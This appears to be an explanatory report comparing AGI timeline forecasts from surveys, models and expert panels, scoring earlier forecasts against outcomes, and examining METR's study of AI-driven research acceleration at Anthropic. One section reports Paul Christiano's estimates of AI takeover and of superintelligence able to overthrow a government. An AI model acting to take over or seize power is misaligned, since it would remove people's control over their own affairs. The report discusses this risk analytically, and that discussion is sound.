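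*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), makes a different kind of extrapolation. Experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

| Source | Date of answer | Sample | Milestone | Conditions | Headline |
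|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 2023 | 774 AI researchers | FAOL | None stated | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel of 339 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel of 60 | Same as LEAP experts | Same as LEAP experts | 50% by 2047 |
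| Erdil | November 2026 | One person | Full automation | None stated | 50% by 2040 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | One modeller | 99% of AI research and development | No deliberate slowdown | 50% by late 2032 |
| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | Over 60,000 evaluations by workers | Most text-based tasks, at minimally sufficient quality | Recent trends persist | 88–97% success by 2030 |
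| Patel | November 2026 | One person | Superintelligence | None stated | "By 2030" |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Three forecasters | Automated Coder | No deliberate slowdown | 50% by November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | The update's authors | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

Even without the 2116 row, the dates are more than twenty years apart. AI Impacts' 2024 wave seems to have produced earlier dates than those in the ESPAI rows (section 4).

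### How much each explanation accounts for

#### Different milestones

The surveys mostly ask about all work, while the models mostly cover AI research or coding. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "a very high bar".

But easier milestones haven't reliably produced earlier dates in surveys. In a 2018 survey described by Convergence Analysis, the median date for AI doing 99% of the tasks people are paid for was 2068. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, the date for 90% of economically relevant tasks was 2060. The ESPAI's date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. LEAP's AGI is less demanding than HLMI in both scope and cost (section 2), yet its date is slightly later. Differences between samples may hide some of the effect of easier milestones, and respondents probably also pay less attention to definitions than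 the people who write them do.

How much of the gap the different milestones explain depends on what a person expects to happen after AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that can do all white-collar work would follow quickly. Someone who expects long delays from robotics, costs and a few tasks that are hard to automate could accept both 2032 for AI research and 2047 for HLMI, and the different milestones would then explain the whole gap. But most ESPAI respondents don't seem to hold this view. They gave a later date for automating the job of AI researcher than for any of the 39 tasks on their list.

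#### Age of the answers

The age of the survey answers can explain only a small part of the gap. The ESPAI answers in the table are three years old, and the HLMI median once moved by 13 years in a single year. But Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was already 2027 in November 2023, so the gap was about twenty years when the survey was new. LEAP's experts gave their date of 2050 within weeks of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, which put the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2030.

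#### Minutes or months of thought

An ESPAI respondent spends about 15 minutes on the whole survey, and a LEAP expert about 44 minutes on each wave. Kwa built METR's simpler model in about 15 hours, and the AI Futures Project has worked on its models for much longer. More thought does not seem to lead to earlier dates, since the XPT's superforecasters did not give early ones after four months. According to Convergence Analysis, their median forecast was a 21% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. The tournament's domain experts gave 46% and 87%.

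Quick answers depend more on how the question is asked. The ESPAI's two question formats gave 2040 and 2057 for HLMI (section 3). METR's 2032 is 8 years before the first date and 25 years before the second, so the apparent gap is about three times as large with the second format.

#### Who chooses to build a model

People rarely spend months modelling the arrival of AGI unless they think it could come fairly soon. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom gives a rough idea of how much this selection matters. The median date was 2040 among people who had attended a conference on AGI, 2048 among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Interest in AGI was therefore associated with dates 8 to 10 years earlier, and the effect may be larger for people who forecast AGI for a living.

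Selection can affect teams with good forecasting records too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Samotsvety's members are selected for their interest in AI. This doesn't show they are wrong, since people may take an interest in AGI because they have seen good evidence that it is close.

#### Evidence from inside the companies

The AI Futures Project moved its dates in November mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and central estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

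Suppose a researcher who expected HLMI in 2047 accepts these figures and assumes that all remaining progress will speed up by the same factor. In late 2026, about 21 years of progress remain at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, it would take 11 years, which moves the date to about 2037. METR's lowest and highest alternative estimates give 2045 and 2034. Company evidence could therefore explain about half of the twenty-year gap between 2047 and 2027 on the central estimate, and about two-thirds on the highest. This holds only if the researcher treats one company's benchmark scores as a measure of progress towards doing every kind of work. Kokotajlo already expected early dates, and the report moved his median by only about a year.

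Outsiders also can't check some of the report's claims. METR concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the speed-up, but the public version leaves out the supporting evidence. METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and presented this figure as a guess.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If he is right, forecasters differ more in how much they believe the companies than in what they can find out. Company leaders see the next generation of AI before anyone else, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

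#### What remains

These explanations overlap, so their effects can't simply be added. People who choose to build these models are also more likely to read METR's reports and to choose AI research as the milestone. But even two people who agreed on all these points could disagree about how quickly AI will improve once it does much of the research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described much the same path, from help with programming to more independent work and finally scientific discovery, but they differed widely on when an intelligence explosion would happen and how fast it would be.

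Conditional questions can isolate this disagreement. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. If two people assume the same test results and still expect different amounts of acceleration, more test results alone won't resolve their disagreement.

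### How the sources feed each other

Modellers use surveys as inputs. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and suggested improving this estimate by asking staff at AI companies how much AI speeds up their work. In his model, if AI can do a share *f* of the tasks, people work 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast, so his range corresponds to a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times.

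If a modeller treats the fourfold speed-up in coding from Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey as a speed-up in research, *f* is 75%, and the rough calculation in section 6 puts 99% automation in early 2030 instead of late 2031. But if researchers spend only half their time coding, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes research about twice as fast (√4), so *f* is 50% and the date is spring 2031. These two interpretations of the same survey answer give dates more than a year apart. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated staff's own reports of their speed-up, and warned that these reports may be too optimistic.

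Panels also use modellers' ideas and data. The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP's fourth wave around the possibility that AI-driven research causes an explosion in capabilities, which is the central mechanism in the AI Futures Model. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast METR's time horizons and saw a current record of 1.5 hours at 80% success. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of just over 3 hours for a new Anthropic model, so panelists who answered in the last few days could use evidence that the others didn't have.

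Commentators also influence one another. Häggström (2026) writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that an interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano added to his reasons for expecting change within months. Convergence Analysis warns of information cascades, in which people adopt a view partly because others hold it. When several people move their dates in the same week after reading the same METR report, the report counts as one piece of evidence, plus whatever each of them added to it.

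### Epoch AI's weighted review of 2023

Epoch AI made an early attempt to combine models with human judgement in January 2023. Its staff estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and methods were essentially accurate, and the probability that each forecaster or group was well calibrated. Epoch AI scaled these probabilities to add up to 1 within each category and averaged them across the team.

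| Source | Weight | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | **2089** |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | After 2100 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | After 2100 |
| Emulating a human brain | 0.03 | 2064 |
| Counting the insights still needed | 0.03 | After 3000 |
| **Human judgement** | | **2045** |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
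| Cotra's own view | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 2059 |

In 2023, then, the models' date was 44 years later than the researchers'. Three of the five models relied on broad historical patterns and used little detail about current AI, so they assigned a lot of probability to dates centuries away. Today's well-known models extrapolate recent AI progress. Models therefore don't inherently produce early dates, and much of the present gap comes from the kind of model people now build.

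The combined date for the models also depended heavily on how staff weighted them. One staff member gave semi-informative priors half the weight. Applying those weights to the published probabilities gives a 26% chance by 2050 and 46% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100. A colleague gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight, which gives a 41% chance by 2050 and 68% by 2100, with a median in the 2060s.

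The two categories weren't independent, since Cotra and Karnofsky both drew on Cotra's model for their personal forecasts. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the weights too literally.

The review is now mainly of historical interest. Sarma and colleagues cover much of the same material with newer sources, including studies that use the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous answers over several rounds. Forecasters also now weight evidence within their models. For example, each member of the AI Futures Project chooses how much to trust time horizons, coding uplift and revenue.

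### Whether to defer to surveys or models

The best argument for deferring to a large survey such as the ESPAI is that it doesn't select researchers for having an opinion about AGI. The survey covers much of the field, and one person's programming mistake can't move its result by months, as one did in the model behind *AI 2027*. AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* also reports that the survey's result on extinction was consistent across four wordings of the question.

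The dates are much less consistent, however. Someone who wants to defer to AI researchers has to use their own judgment to choose between 2047 and 2116. Survey respondents may also put AGI a comfortable distance away out of habit. Convergence Analysis mentions "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always place advanced AI about thirty years ahead. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put it about 27 years ahead, and respondents to the 2023 ESPAI and the 2026 LEAP experts both put it 24 years ahead. The 2016 and 2022 ESPAI waves fit the rule less well, at 45 and 38 years.

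The advantage of a model is that readers can see which assumptions produce its date, test them and replace them when new measurements arrive, which they can't do with a survey answer such as "2047". But these assumptions can be guesses, and changing just one could move the original AI Futures Model's coding date by 21 years (section 6), about as much as the whole gap between models and surveys. Someone who deferred to models in general in 2023 would also have got a date of 2089 from Epoch AI's review.

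Readers can combine a model's forecast with a survey's. Suppose a model puts the chance of some milestone by 2031 at 80% and a survey puts it at 20%. Someone who thinks the model has a one-in-four chance of being the better guide, and otherwise trusts the survey, should estimate the chance at 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%. Even a reader who is fairly sceptical of the model would then have good reason to prepare for an early date. Surveys are most useful for showing how much informed people disagree, and models for showing which new evidence should change the forecast.

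### What commentators were forecasting in November 2026

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave a series of lectures and an interview that month. Reports of his views contained four different probabilities. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gave 1 in 3. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the figures in their headlines. The fourth is in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

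| Reported by | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 1 in 3 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government exists | One year | No slowing down |
| Constantin | About 10% | AI takes over | Next year | None in the headline |
| EconoTimes | Near 50% | AI takes over | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Mowshowitz | 50% | Things end disastrously | None given | Companies press ahead as fast as they can |

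These numbers are compatible. If the first two share the same conditions, Christiano thinks such a system has about a 30% chance of taking over within the year (10% divided by 33%). If the 10% already allows for a possible slowdown, the figure without a slowdown would be higher. The last two rows may be the same estimate in different words. A reader who saw only the headlines could still think he had changed his mind, or that the journalists disagreed about what he said.

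Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean when they talk about "timelines":

- an AI system with particular abilities exists
- AI has some effect on the physical world
- people can no longer change the outcome
- AI has taken over AI research
- AI is visibly in charge
- everyone is dead

Christiano's 1 in 3 estimate is for the first of these events, and his 10% estimate is for the fifth. The fifth could happen years after the first, or never.

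The sceptics' statements are just as hard to compare. A reader of Patel's essay objected that he used AI at work every day and that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Both could be right, because the reader was describing AI in 2026 and Patel was forecasting AI in 2030. The reader gave no date or probability to compare with Patel's forecast, and Patel's "expect" could mean 55% or 95%.

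Forecasts are easier to compare when forecasters answer the same question, as the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo shows. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but these dates, 13 years apart, are for different events. Patel also reports the probability each gave for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that either probability justified serious planning. Despite his late median, Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

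### How to compare two forecasts fairly

METR's simpler model and LEAP's AGI forecast, both from the first half of 2026, serve as the example.

1. Write out both milestones and check whether one should come first. LEAP's AGI has to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, AI research included, so METR's milestone will probably come earlier.
2. Compare probabilities for the same date. METR's model gives 50% by late 2032. LEAP's experts give 25% by 2039, so their figure for 2032 must be no higher than that.
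3. Match the conditions. Multiplying by the experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100 lowers their figure to at most 20%. METR's model assumes no deliberate slowdown. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past 2032 should lower its 50% to 40%.
4. Check when people answered and what they could have known. Here the answers are about three months apart, and both came before METR's report on Anthropic.
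5. Find out how the organisers asked the question, and whether another format or wording gave a different date.
6. List the evidence that the two sources share, and count it only once if they agree.
7. Decide whether the remaining difference is a contradiction. A person could believe both 40% and 20% by expecting some years to pass between automated AI research and a majority vote that AGI exists. To find out whether the two groups really disagree, ask each of them the other's question.

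## Checking forecasts against events

Comparing forecasts can show that two groups disagree, but finding out which was closer requires waiting for the outcome and measuring the errors. Some AI forecasts made between 2022 and 2025 can now be checked this way.

### Scoring a probability and a whole curve

The Brier score (section 5) squares the gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 7% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

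Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and answers 30% expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If they answer 10% to look bolder, they expect a worse score of 0.25. One bad score doesn't prove that a forecast was poor, because someone who gives 7% to a hundred unrelated events should see about seven of them happen.

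A forecast distribution for a date answers many yes-or-no questions at once: whether the milestone will have arrived by the end of 2026, by the end of 2027, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*.

*F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by time *t*. *H*(*t*) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. In this invented example, time is measured in whole years and the milestone arrives during 2027. Ana spreads her probability over several years, and Ben puts all of his on 2029.

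| End of | Ana's curve | Ben's curve | Arrived? | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% | No | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2027 | 30% | 0% | Yes | 0.49 | 1 |
| 2028 | 50% | 0% | Yes | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2029 | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2030 | 90% | 100% | Yes | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.85 | 2 |

Ben's score is his error in years. Ana's median was a year late, but because she gave some probability to earlier dates, she scores better than someone who was certain of 2028, who would get 1. Scoring can begin before the milestone arrives, since each year-end settles one row. Scoring also needs a final date, because without one a forecaster who gave 10% to "never" would have another 0.01 added to their score every year.

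### The XPT after three years

The XPT's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (section 5). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

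Both groups underestimated how much AI would achieve, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved, and Brier scores that treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' score | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
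| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Either group would have scored better on these four questions by answering 50% every time.

Superforecasters were still as accurate as the experts overall, partly because they also expected less progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were closer to the outcomes. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because expecting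 slow change made superforecasters more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI, the overall tie is little help in deciding whom to trust on AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. With that improvement, there was weak evidence that the forecasts beat assuming no change, but not that they beat extending the trend. Anyone who presents an elaborate AI forecast should therefore publish a plain trend line beside it and score both.

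### LEAP's first results

LEAP began in 2025, so fewer of its forecasts have come due. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of them with events up to October 2026. Todd sits on the panel and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The table combines his comparison with group medians from Murphy and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's reports on the fourth and eighth waves.

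| Quantity | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
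| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Only 23% of experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, and it passed that level more than four years early. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

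Todd treats the time-horizon forecast of about 3 hours as already beaten, but in May the record had passed only the public's median forecast. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were still slightly above it, although more than seven months remained. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

The programming result is based on 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leading models had each solved one and together had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast was still far too low, but the jump in the score overstates how much AI had improved.

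Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The institute had shown panelists an outdated starting point of 2% (section 2), which may explain much of the error.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what the leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

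He gives two reasons for his early errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Suppose a score doubles every period, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first step and adds 2 points each time expects 10% at the end instead of 32%.

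#### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Members of LEAP might have been too cautious because few of them expected AGI soon. They can be compared with the 421 respondents to the AI Digest's survey for 2025, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI published the survey's results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
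| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: combined annualised revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI's FrontierMath score to within a point a year ahead, while most LEAP panelists, who were asked later about a later date, underestimated the score AI had reached by that date. The two groups differ in many ways, but the contrast makes it hard to call the progress unforeseeable.

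Even this group's revenue forecast was off by almost half. The survey had given respondents a starting total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct total gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains only a small part of the error.

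Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

### The Millennium Prize Problem

Forecasters had made several predictions about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem before OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

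| Source | When asked | Forecast | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | AI solves an unsolved problem of this kind |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | From October 2024 | Median of December 2035 | AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 60% by 2040 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists |

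The ESPAI figure comes from Todd, and the second row from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). 277 experts responded to the LEAP wave that included the question (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

AI reached the ESPAI milestone about 28 years before the median date. How surprised the researchers should be depends on how much probability they gave to the two years after their forecasts, which can't be determined from the median alone. A researcher who thought success was equally likely each year, with a 50% chance overall within thirty years, would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, for a Brier score of 0.92. Someone who expected either a very early success or a very late one could have had the same median and a much better score.

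The scores of LEAP's experts depend on the deadline. They gave the event a 60% chance by 2040, which scores 0.16. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that they also gave it a 20% chance by 2030, which scores 0.64. Both scores come from the same event and largely the same beliefs. The experts also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of them gave more than 81% by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

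Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, the forecast that produced the 0.86 at the start of this section. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. He notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open mathematics problems by October, which makes it unlikely that forecasters were just unlucky with one. A few people did foresee it, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted such a success in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

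Metaculus's question is stricter than the others because it requires journal publication and an AI system that worked independently. A forecaster could be right about the mathematics and still wait years for the question to resolve.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* presents its forecasts as a story. To score them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, took its numerical predictions for 2025 and gave each a pace. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the story predicted, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

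For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the valuation reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later, but it actually took about six months, until October. By this simple calculation, the valuation grew at about a third of the pace in the story.

The two authors then grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, or roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered this a worse measure, but a reader who prefers it would give the forecasts a noticeably different grade. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75% on their preferred measure.

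Several of the component grades also depend on the starting point:

- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the graph they had published.
- AI's help with software research was behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.
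- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the story had 85%.
- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

A small change in the pace moves the later dates a good deal. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from August 2027 to December 2028. Neither calculation accounts for slower growth in computing power and staff. When Lifland and Kokotajlo included that, the 65% dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

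A pace below 100% also doesn't mean the authors were too optimistic, because their medians were later than the story's dates (section 1). The story's revenue figure was even too low. Todd points out that the story has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The authors judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. But they were grading their own work, and wording such as "struggle to get widespread usage" is open to interpretation. They published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its outcome, so others can redo the numerical grading.

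### The November 2026 revision

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the whole team forecast that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

#### What METR estimated

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually close look inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and received no payment from Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that one researcher told the team that some ideas used to take a day or two of programming to try, and that he now tried more of them with AI's help.

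METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate behind this conclusion was 1.9 (section 9), which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

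Lifland and colleagues combined the 1.9 figure with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and inferred that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. A rough version of the calculation multiplies the extra speed, 0.9, by 80% and adds 1, which gives 1.72. The result depends heavily on both inputs.

| Overall speed | If AI causes 80% of the extra speed | If AI causes 50% |
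|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Kokotajlo's August curve, the most aggressive of the team's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. *AI 2027* had placed that speedup around April 2027, so events were five months ahead of its scenario on this measure, though they had been behind it on most others.

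If the 1.7 is right, that 4% forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92. Outsiders can't settle whether it is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public can see the benchmark curve behind the 1.9, but has much less evidence for judging the 80%.

#### Filtering the simulated futures

Lifland and colleagues kept the August model and made its output agree with the new estimate:

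1. They left the equations and the range for each input as they were.
2. They simulated many futures.
3. They discarded every future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match the 1.7.
4. They read off the SAR dates in the futures that remained.

Half of the remaining futures had SAR by February 2027. The dates came later when the team also required that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. A rise in the speedup from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that pass only the November test.

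Filtering is a standard way to learn from a surprise, but it attributes the whole surprise to the model's inputs and none of it to its equations. Suppose the team had been 90% confident in the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and 10% confident in some other account, which gave it a 30% chance. Multiplying each confidence by the matching chance gives weights of 3.6% and 3%, so confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 55% after the observation. The filtered date of February 2027 still comes entirely from the model, even though the observation makes the model less credible in this example. The team looked for reasons why its model had been wrong but reported no strong conclusion.

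It therefore also used simpler methods that need less of the model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Model filtered for 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's own chart of how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
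| A small model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further speed-ups from automation, which would make their estimates too late. Staff may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the last estimate too early.

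The team gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The team wrote that it had published quickly because of the urgency, and that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions.

#### Objections to the new dates

Other readers of METR's study reached similar conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no clear bottleneck.

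Karthik Tadepalli also largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he explained why he had become less comfortable with them.

His first objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while the TED-AI forecast also assumes that AI would then quickly come to excel at everything else. People who forecast later dates usually doubt that assumption, because AI may lack training data outside AI research. METR's study provides no evidence on this point, so the objection weakens the TED-AI date but not the SAR date.

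The second concerns computing power for experiments. METR said that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain much of the acceleration, but did not rule out experimental compute as a cause. Tadepalli estimates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. He also argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would give them more chips. If so, part of the speedup attributed to AI in the 1.7 figure came from the extra chips, although the company may have bought them because AI had made chips more useful.

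Tadepalli also doubts reports of how much AI helps. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff estimated that AI sped up their own work by as much as 12 times in October 2026. Tadepalli had used a speed-up of 7 times to show that AI could account for the acceleration. He later worked out that, with a speed-up that large, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

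The two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest AI and GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped them, so the 1.3 figure understates the benefit of AI compared with having none. The question is still better than the poll because people have to name something they would give up. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Four misses or one

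Many of the forecasting errors above are in the same direction, but they are not independent because they have a common cause. Large language models improved faster than people expected, which raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together and probably helped at the Olympiad.

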